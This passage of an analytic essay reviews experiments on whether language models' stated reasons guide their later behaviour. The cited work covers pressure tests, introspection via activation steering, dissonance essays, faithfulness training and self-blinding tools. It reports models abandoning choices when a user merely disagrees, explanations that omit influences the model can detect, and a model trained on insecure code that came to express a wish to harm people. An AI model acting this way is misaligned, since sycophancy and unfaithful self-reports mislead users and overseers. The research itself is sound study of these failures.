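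Wu's pressure condition counts against a strong form of anchoring. The user described the model's choice correctly but added, "I think you should reconsider", and said that the other response was much better. Among the thirteen models with usable data, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%, even though the models' full reasons were still in the conversation. (A coding error had mixed the two kinds of message for the other two models.) So most models, helped by their stated reasons, would correct a user who misreported their choice, but those reasons did little to stop them from dropping the choice when a user merely disagreed with it.

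The user in Wu's experiment offered no argument, so the models did not change their answers in response to a better reason. Still, giving way to the user isn't always a fault. Which of two chatbot responses is better is partly a matter of taste, and the user may be the one affected by the choice. A recruiter whose manager said the same thing might well give in too, but Wu did not test the message on people.

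Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their first preference was weak. However, Wu classed a preference as weak if it differed from the original human label for the pair, and such a preference can still be strong.

### Words put in a model's mouth

An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tests whether models use anything besides the text of the conversation. Researchers at Anthropic showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. They filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident.

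The researchers repeated this after adding a pattern to the model's internal activity, which they had previously recorded for the concept of bread, at a point before the word "bread" appeared. The wording of the conversation was the same, but the model became less likely to disown the word. It tended to say that it had meant to use the word, and made up an explanation of how bread had come to mind.

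The model seems to have checked the word against something in its earlier internal activity, such as a trace of what it had been about to say, because the change made a difference even though no text had changed. Adding the pattern later, during the question about the word, did not have a similar effect. The researchers also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, to make sure the pattern had not overwritten what it had read.

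The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the researchers describe the ability as highly unreliable. They also think models could use a mixture of methods, including making a new estimate of how likely the word was. The result still matters for the dispute about avowals, because it makes little sense to hold a speaker to her word if she can't tell her own words from words someone else has attributed to her. Some models can partly tell the difference. They can also make the same mistake as the people in Lund, who explained choices they had never made. Hao and colleagues' models made a similar mistake when they treated an instruction planted in their thinking as their own decision.

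### Essays about Putin

A reason is a better guide to later behaviour if it also affects answers to questions other than the one that prompted it. Psychologists and computer scientists looked for such an effect in GPT-4o using a version of the induced-compliance experiment, in which people argue for a view they may not hold.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about a statistical topic. They then introduced an unrelated task, telling it to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge to rate Putin's leadership, impact on Russia, economic record and vision. In a second study with 900 runs, they also varied whether GPT-4o was offered a choice of essay. In some runs they told it that it could freely choose, while hinting that one kind would be more useful, and in others they simply told it which to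 write.

| Shift in ratings compared with the neutral essay, in standard deviations | Told which essay to write | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Towards Putin, after an essay for him | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Against Putin, after an essay against him | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Lehr and colleagues call these effects enormous by human standards. But the effects are measured in standard deviations, and repeated runs of one model probably vary less than the opinions of different people. The same shift on the rating scale would therefore produce a larger effect size for the model than for people.

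The researchers accept that an essay in the context could shift later text toward its position without involving anything like a human attitude. They think this can't explain the effect of choice, which in theories of human dissonance depends on a sense of oneself as an agent. They also had another model rate the essays, and found that better essays in the free-choice runs did not explain the difference. They conclude that GPT-4o has an analogue of a human self, but not that it is sentient.

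Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reran the first study three times with one change. In some runs GPT-4o wrote the essay, and in others the user's message included it. The ratings moved toward the essay's position in both cases. They argue that it makes no difference who wrote the text, because it all becomes part of the same context.

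This is a good objection to treating the basic effect as self-persuasion. A person may also find someone else's essay convincing, but nobody would call that self-consistency. The objection doesn't address the effect of choice, since the reruns didn't vary choice. Cummins and colleagues offer no data on that point, but argue that models often react to small, arbitrary changes in a prompt, such as "You can freely choose". Testing many wordings of both instructions would show whether the idea of choice matters or only particular phrases do. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), the original team, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, deny that they attributed human qualities to the model and say that new data refute the evidence against them.

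The human evidence is also weaker than either team suggests. In Vaidis and colleagues' large replication with people, having a choice made no significant difference. If that result is right, GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice resembles the textbook account of people more than actual human behavior. The model may have learned this sensitivity from decades of writing about dissonance, in which choice is supposed to matter.

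What a model does earlier in a conversation may not always change what it later says it thinks. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) put agents built from language models through three classic dissonance experiments. Some agents were designed to follow a psychological theory of attitude change. A comparison agent, the "Minimal actor", showed no attitude change in any condition. The Minimal actor's result is more informative here, because agents designed around a theory can be expected to behave as the theory says.

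### Does it matter whose view it was?

Other evidence suggests that models do respond to who supposedly gave an answer. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to prevent serious harm, and recorded each model's answer on a seven-point scale. They then presented each dilemma again with a different answer, which they falsely attributed to the model itself, the user or another AI. Answers attributed to the model itself generally influenced it more.

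This design is closer to the Lund experiments than Wu's is. As with the altered tablet in Lund, nothing available to the models contradicted the false report. Both people and models moved towards a view they had never expressed, partly because someone told them it was theirs.

The result also limits what we can conclude from the Putin reruns. The essay had an effect even when the model hadn't written it, but labeling a position "your previous answer" can increase its effect. The label can do this without the model having a self. In ordinary text, someone who has said that promises are sacred usually goes on to say similar things, so we would expect a model trained to continue text to follow the label.

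The models didn't follow everything in their context, either. In another of Wang and Koch's studies, the models read an argument for a position different from their own. They often adopted that position when it was two points away. When it was four or more points away, they became less sure of their original answer but almost never adopted the one in the argument. On simple factual questions, the effect of distance mostly disappeared.

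### Is this the feedback that Peters asked for?

Peters's premise that explanations don't influence later decisions is false of language models within a single conversation. A model's output changed what it produced next in all three cases: the inserted mistakes, the hidden first answers and the essays. Peters's argument can therefore be used against chatbots only without that premise.

But Peters claims specifically that people decide later cases by the reason they gave, not just that giving it influences them. The experiments on models mostly tested whether a model repeats an answer to the same question, or defends the same choice between the same two responses. The Putin study went a little further, because the essay affected ratings of several aspects of the same man. None of these experiments, nor those on people, tested whether a reason given for one decision governed a later decision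 about something new.

The screening model would be a convenient subject for the missing test. The experimenter would give it a second pair of CVs, with the more experienced candidate listed second, and vary only the text that came before. These results are invented:

| Text in the conversation before the second pair | Picks the more experienced candidate |
|---|---|
| A neutral description of the first two CVs | 20 of 100 |
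| "Experience matters most", as the user's opinion | 45 of 100 |
| "Experience matters most", as the model's own reason | 50 of 100 |

The model's explanation raises the figure by 30 points, but 25 of those would have appeared if the user had written the same sentence, so only 5 depend on the reason being the model's own. The full 30 points matter for predicting the next decision, and they would meet Peters's demand for feedback. The 5 points are a better measure of whether the model was living up to something it had said. Another group of conversations should use an explanation that cites references instead of experience, to test whether the choices follow the content of the reason or the model just reads more carefully after any explanation.

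### Consistency and commitment

On the mindshaping view, giving a reason creates an obligation. A model can keep its answers consistent with what it said earlier in the conversation without taking on any obligation, just as a novelist keeps a character's details consistent.

How the models abandoned their choices is more informative than how they kept them. Under pressure, Wu's models changed their avowals to fit the user rather than regulating themselves upward or downward. A commitment that disappears when someone says "I think you should reconsider" would be of little use to a rejected applicant, since the next user of the screening software may also have preferences.

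Models could have commitments even though their consistency depends on a written record. People also use diaries, minutes and signed contracts to stay consistent, and the participants in Lund followed a false record on a tablet. Models could have commitments even if they are only continuing a text in a plausible way. If that process led a model to apply its stated reason to new cases and resist pressure to change it without grounds, its behavior would provide most of what others want from a commitment.

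Some models already do a small part of this when they correct a user who misreports their choice. But they mostly fail to distinguish good reasons for changing an answer from bad ones. A person committed to judging by experience can reasonably give way when a colleague shows her that her chosen candidate's experience was in a different trade, but she should hold firm when he says only that he likes the other candidate better. An experimenter could give the screening model both kinds of objection after it has cited experience, and compare how often it changes its choice. If it changed its choice equally often for both, an applicant could learn very little from its earlier explanation about how it would treat her once anyone had objected.

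## Whether a model's explanations have effects beyond the conversation

Writing an explanation does not change a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the network responds to text. An explanation given in one conversation therefore has no forward effect on a fresh one, and we can conclude this without an experiment. If the screening model cites experience on Monday and receives two new CVs in a fresh conversation on Tuesday, it will choose just as it would have if it had cited references on Monday or given no explanation.

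Experiments with separate conversations can't show whether models learn from explaining themselves. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, then told them the correct matches and asked for an explanation. DeepSeek V4 wrote about stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, yet in other sessions it was the least accurate of the six models and the most confident. This is a small case study, and every session started from scratch, so no insight could have carried over.

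An explanation can affect a model after the conversation ends if someone saves the text and shows it to the model again or uses it to train the model.

### Saved notes

Some chatbots have a memory, which is software that saves notes from one conversation and adds them to the input of later ones. If the screening model's note reads "I chose her for her experience", that sentence can be in its input when it screens the next CVs. The note doesn't change the model's weights. It is additional text at the start of the conversation, so it probably has the same kinds of effect as the model's earlier text within a conversation. A model that abandons its reasons as soon as a user disagrees will presumably do the same with reasons from a saved note.

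The note also has no effect unless the software retrieves it. Suppose that seeing its old reason makes the model pick the more experienced candidate 50% of the time instead of 20%, and that the software retrieves the note for 60 vacancies out of 100. Across all vacancies, the model picks that candidate 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38% of the time, so the forward effect is 18 points instead of 30. The software retrieves a note word for word or not at all, whereas people forget more gradually. In Lund, the attitudes of people who had argued for an altered answer moved about a third of the way back within a week.

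A saved note can also make a false explanation influence later choices. If list order drove the first choice, the note gives the wrong reason for it, but next month the model will read the note as a record of how it decides. This is the kind of feedback that Peters thought automated systems lacked. To test for it, an experimenter could let the model write its own note after a choice that list order had caused, then compare its choices between new CVs in fresh conversations with and without the note.

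Even a strong effect would depend entirely on the file. If the employer deletes the only note, the model immediately goes back to its old choices, whereas a recruiter who loses her diary can still rely on her experience.

### Training a model to disclose what swayed it

Training changes a model's weights, and two studies from 2026 used it to bring models' explanations into line with their decisions.

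In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) gave a model a question containing a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and then the same question without the cue. A second model, the simulator, read the first question with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicted what the model would answer without the cue. The reasoning counted as faithful if the prediction was right. Otherwise, an untrained copy of the model rewrote the reasoning to state the cue's influence. Hase and Potts kept the rewrites that led the simulator to the right prediction, and trained the model towards them and away from the originals.

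The training was not meant to stop the model from following cues. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband had been saving, and the user adds, "I think the answer is no". Before training, the model noted the user's opinion in its reasoning, called the act minor, and answered no without acknowledging that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, the model wrote that it would normally answer yes, and then "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered no.

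The score is the geometric mean of how often the simulator detects a cue's influence when there was one and how often it detects none when there was none. A model that always claims to have followed the cue therefore scores zero, as does one that never claims this. The score penalises false claims of influence as well as omissions.

| Score out of 100 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
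| GPT-OSS-20B, general knowledge questions like those in training | 51 | 79 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical exam questions, none in training | 25 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B, kinds of cue not used in training | 35 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B, cues recommending an answer | 34 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B, cues warning against an answer | 53 | 57 |

The improvement carried over to new subjects and new cues, but not to warnings. Hase and Potts also trained the model on warnings, such as a fake programmer's comment marking an option as incorrect. The model learned the training examples perfectly but hardly improved on new questions.

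Just describing the test to Qwen3-235B raised its score by 11 points, compared with 36 from training. The model could therefore report some influences without training when told what the researchers wanted.

The training improved general self-knowledge much less. When the second question was a variation on the first, with no planted cue, the simulator's predictions improved by only about 2 points. In another experiment, Hase and Potts put the cue only in the question the simulator had to predict, not in the one the model explained, so the model had to guess which cue to discuss. The model seems to have learned to look for a suspicious sentence in the prompt and report whether it mattered. A screening model with this training might still fail to mention list order, because list order isn't a sentence in the prompt.

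Changing the explanations could also have changed the decisions, and Hase and Potts chose the training settings partly to prevent this. When they gave extra weight to the most informative explanations, models could start to follow cues more often. When they gave them less weight, models sometimes followed cues less while their explanations improved. The effect on decisions therefore depended on this weighting, not just on what the model had learned to say about itself.

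### Knowing and telling

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) separated two abilities that a good explanation needs. They inserted words into questions and checked whether the model's answer changed. For example, a model asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report might answer "to be helpful", but switch to "to take credit" if the word "secretly" is inserted before "stayed late".

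Researchers trained two small models to say yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The correlation between these reports and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen3-8B. If half the words mattered, a model could get a correlation of 0.54 by saying yes for 77% of the words that mattered and 23% of those that didn't. But when the same models explained their answers in ordinary prose, they often wrote that the word had made no difference.

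So a model can be able to detect an influence and still leave it out of its explanation. Such an omission doesn't fit the definition of confabulation well, since the model has some access to the cause. (It may have learned which words tend to change answers, though, instead of how to examine its own decision.)

Cheah and colleagues then trained fresh copies, this time rewarding explanations that mentioned the inserted word when it had mattered and left it out when it hadn't. The correlation between influence and mention reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. Although Llama was trained only on inserted words, it also became slightly better at disclosing the influence of a user's opinion, with a correlation of 0.18. That is roughly what we'd see if it mentioned 59% of the opinions that mattered and 41% of those that didn't. Qwen's training did not transfer to opinions, and training on opinions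 did not transfer to inserted words for either model.

Cheah and colleagues labelled the influential words before training and didn't check them again. They acknowledge that the models' decisions may have drifted towards those labels during training. If so, part of the apparent improvement in the explanations would come from a change in the models' behaviour.

### Training on what a character would say

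To test whether a model's explanations affect its behaviour, researchers have to start with what the model says about itself and see whether its behaviour follows. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a reason to expect that it might. They compare a language model to an author who has learned to write many characters, and an assistant such as Claude to one of those characters. On this view, training the model on a reply also gives it evidence about what sort of character would say such a thing.

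A model trained to write insecure code also began expressing a wish to harm people. One explanation is that someone who slips security holes into code is probably malicious, so the training made the character the model plays more malicious. When researchers trained on the same code but had the user explicitly ask for insecure code, the wider effect disappeared. The reason behind an act therefore seems to affect what a model learns from it.

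Marks and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." This description was enough to make the model answer in German when told to answer as Pangolin, although the training included no examples of it doing so. But the description was in the third person, and answering in German is much easier than judging candidates by experience. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their theory covers.

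Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, ran a closer test. They had GPT-4o write short first-person reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who believed she was incapable, capable, worthless, worthy, unlovable or lovable. Hardly any of the reactions named the belief. For each belief, they trained a separate version of each of ten models on about 340 reactions.

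The researchers then gave some of the trained versions factual questions. When the models had to answer, the "incapable" and "capable" versions got about the same number right. When "I don't know" was an option, the incapable version chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both could answer. It was also more likely to stop trying after being told that an answer was wrong. Its training had included no factual questions.

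In these models, a way of talking about buses changed how a model handled a quiz. That effect is further from the original statement than anything tested in the human experiments in Lund, where people repeated an opinion they had defended. But only one other prediction held in all five sets of models that the researchers checked: the "worthless" versions were less likely to state a need of their own. The "unlovable" versions had no clear behavioural trait, and none of the beliefs affected how readily a model conformed.

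### The avowal or a shared cause

When the incapable version answered "I don't know", the conversation contained only the question, with no earlier statement from the model that it was incapable. Its behaviour came from the changed weights, and the same change may have produced both its gloomy remarks and its caution.

Wu and colleagues found some evidence for a shared cause. For each belief, they identified a single direction in which training had shifted the model's internal activity. Adding that direction to an untrained model moved its questionnaire answers towards the belief. In the best cases, this effect was 30% to 60% as large as that of training. This result concerns the questionnaire, so it doesn't show that the direction also produces the "I don't know" answers.

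They also presented the same sentences as the thoughts of someone called Sam. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers that fitted the belief rose by 22.0 percentage points after training on the model's "own" reactions and by 16.5 after training on Sam's thoughts. Three-quarters of the effect therefore remained when the sentences were attributed to someone else. The other quarter may depend on the reactions being presented as the model's own, although the two formats also differed in other ways.

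An internal cause isn't an objection in itself, since what people say about themselves presumably also affects them through something in their heads. The important difference is what triggers the change. The student in Lund who argued for free homework help shifted her own opinion by arguing. A model's weights don't change when it calls itself incapable in conversation, however often it does so. They change when a developer trains it on such remarks, which the developer can write even if the model has never made any.

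Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, changed models' internal activity directly instead of training them. In three small models, they found a direction in this activity along which the models agreed more with claims that they were conscious, and added it while the models answered questionnaires. The models then attributed more mind to themselves and to almost everything else.

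| Average rating of how much mind something has, from 0 to 10 | Normal models | With the added direction | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 7.04 | – |
| Non-human animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Other natural things | 2.26 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 |

The altered models' answers also showed more religious belief, and leaned towards belief in life after death instead of against it. Their answers to a standard American social survey moved closer to people's. The word "restores" in the title fits these results better than those in the table, where the altered models' answers attributed more than three times as much mind to technology as people's answers did.

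The experiment can't show that claiming to be conscious caused the other answers, because the researchers changed the model's activity before it claimed anything. Kim and colleagues leave the causal pathway open. In every condition, the models rated their own minds about the same as those of chatbots in general, so the direction may control how readily a model attributes mind to anything, including itself. An experimenter could isolate the claim's effect by inserting "I am conscious" into the conversation as the model's own earlier statement, without directly altering its internal activity. If its answers about God stayed the same, the claim alone would have had no effect on them.

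Most of these outcomes are also the models' answers to questionnaires. They show that a model that makes one claim about itself tends to make others, but not that it acts on those claims.

### Self-descriptions that don't predict behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared 12 models' answers on personality questionnaires with their behavior on tasks that included a card game measuring risk-taking, a test of social bias, and moral dilemmas in which the user disagreed with the model's first answer. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. The clearest exception was Qwen3-235B, for which 82% of the links ran in the expected direction.

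The comparison with people is indirect. Han and colleagues took the expected directions from earlier studies and did not give people the same tasks, so we don't know how often a human sample would have matched them. Studies of people also usually compare different individuals, whereas Han and colleagues looked for links within each model across repeated runs with different prompts and settings, which is a bit like asking whether one person takes more risks on days when she rates herself slightly more outgoing. Individuals vary a lot, but these models' self-descriptions varied little.

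Another of their experiments avoids this problem because it did change the models' avowals. When the researchers instructed models to be agreeable, the models' ratings of their own agreeableness rose sharply. The researchers expected these models to switch to the user's view on the dilemmas more often, but they were no more likely to do so.

Wu and colleagues got a different result when they described a belief in the prompt instead of training it in. The behavioural effects then appeared in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. The choice of behaviour may explain the difference. Someone who feels incapable would naturally say "I don't know", whereas an agreeable person can be pleasant and still think the user is wrong about a moral dilemma. If so, a model's statements about itself guide only behaviour that follows from them fairly directly. "I go by experience" should then be a favourable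 case, because it specifies almost exactly how to judge the next two CVs.

### Asking a copy that doesn't know

A recruiter who suspects she is biased can have a colleague shuffle the CVs or cover up the names. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B a way to do something similar. The models made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, from descriptions that included race and gender. The researchers also recorded each model's decisions with those details removed.

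Telling the models to ignore race and gender reduced the average bias somewhat, but moved individual decisions further from the ones they made without that information. For GPT-4.1, the average gap between decisions made with and without the information was 3.85 in log-odds, a measure of how strongly the model leans towards yes. The gap rose to 4.64 when the researchers told the model to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when they asked what it would have decided if it hadn't known them. The models couldn't work out what they would have decided without the information, which people also find hard.

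Christian and Mazor then gave each model a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of itself. The copy receives only what the model sends, so the model can leave out race and gender and read the copy's decision.

| Share of cases in which the model consulted a copy | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about bias | 3% | 0% |
| "Don't discriminate" | 0% | 1% |
| "Ignore race and gender" | 24% | 30% |
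| "What would you decide if you didn't know?" | 35% | 8% |

Even when the models did consult a copy, they often revealed the person's gender by leaving in "he" or "she". When the researchers gave the models a properly blinded copy's answer, both nearly always followed it, and the significant racial and gender biases disappeared. In a second set of cases, which involved disputes between the user and someone else, the models made an exception for the user more often. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when it sided with the user and 76% when it didn't.

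This is the closest any of these models comes to managing itself as Strijbos and de Bruin's recruiter does. The only self-knowledge it requires is realising that a fact might sway the decision. A screening model could use the same tool to show a copy of itself the two CVs in the opposite order.

But the user supplied the aim of ignoring race and gender, and the researchers supplied the tool. They didn't test whether a model that had said "I judge people only on their merits" would then check whether it did. The result for "Don't discriminate" is discouraging because that instruction sounds the most like an ordinary value, and it prompted almost no checking. Someone who holds that value but never wonders whether she lives up to it is in the position of Bortolotti's company director. The effect here also doesn't last beyond the conversation, so the model will need the same instruction and tool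 next time.

### Who does the regulating?

In all these studies, most of the intervention came from outside the model. Hase and Potts decided which explanations to reward, GPT-4o wrote the gloomy reactions, and Christian and Mazor supplied the tool. A critic can fairly object that this is not self-regulation, because on de Bruin and Strijbos's account the speaker herself notices and closes the gap between what she says and what she does.

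But nobody learns to regulate themselves alone. Parents make children keep promises before the children see the point, and in McGeer's account adults still need other people to hold them to account. Other people can even choose what someone avows, as the researchers in Lund did when they altered participants' answers. If outside influence ruled out self-regulation, people wouldn't regulate themselves either.

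The reply succeeds on that point, but social criticism usually starts from what the person said. If the recruiter told an applicant that she went by experience, her colleagues will complain when she ignores experience. If she had said "references", they would have held her to that instead. In the training studies, the model's earlier statements about itself made no such difference. Hase and Potts trained explanations to match what the model had done, and Wu and colleagues would have used the same reactions whatever the model had said before.

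A developer could make training more like social criticism by collecting the screening model's stated reasons, checking whether its later choices followed them, and training it to choose by those reasons. The model's explanations would then affect its decisions in new conversations, with the developer acting as the critical colleague. As with people, this would reinforce foolish reasons as well as good ones.

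People also need less supervision over time. A child who has learned to keep promises can make a new one and keep it without being taught again, and the recruiter can adopt a new standard over the weekend. A model with fixed weights and no memory can't carry a new reason from one conversation to the next, however well its developers trained it. With a memory, it might need less supervision if it had been trained to write down its reasons, look them up before the next decision and consult a blinded copy of itself when it suspects a bias. The developers would have instilled these habits, as parents do, but the model would supply the particular reasons.

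The people who run the system still have most of that control. The employer can delete the screening model's notes or replace the model with a newer one that was never given them. An applicant who wants to know whether two more years of experience will help her would do better to ask the employer than the model.
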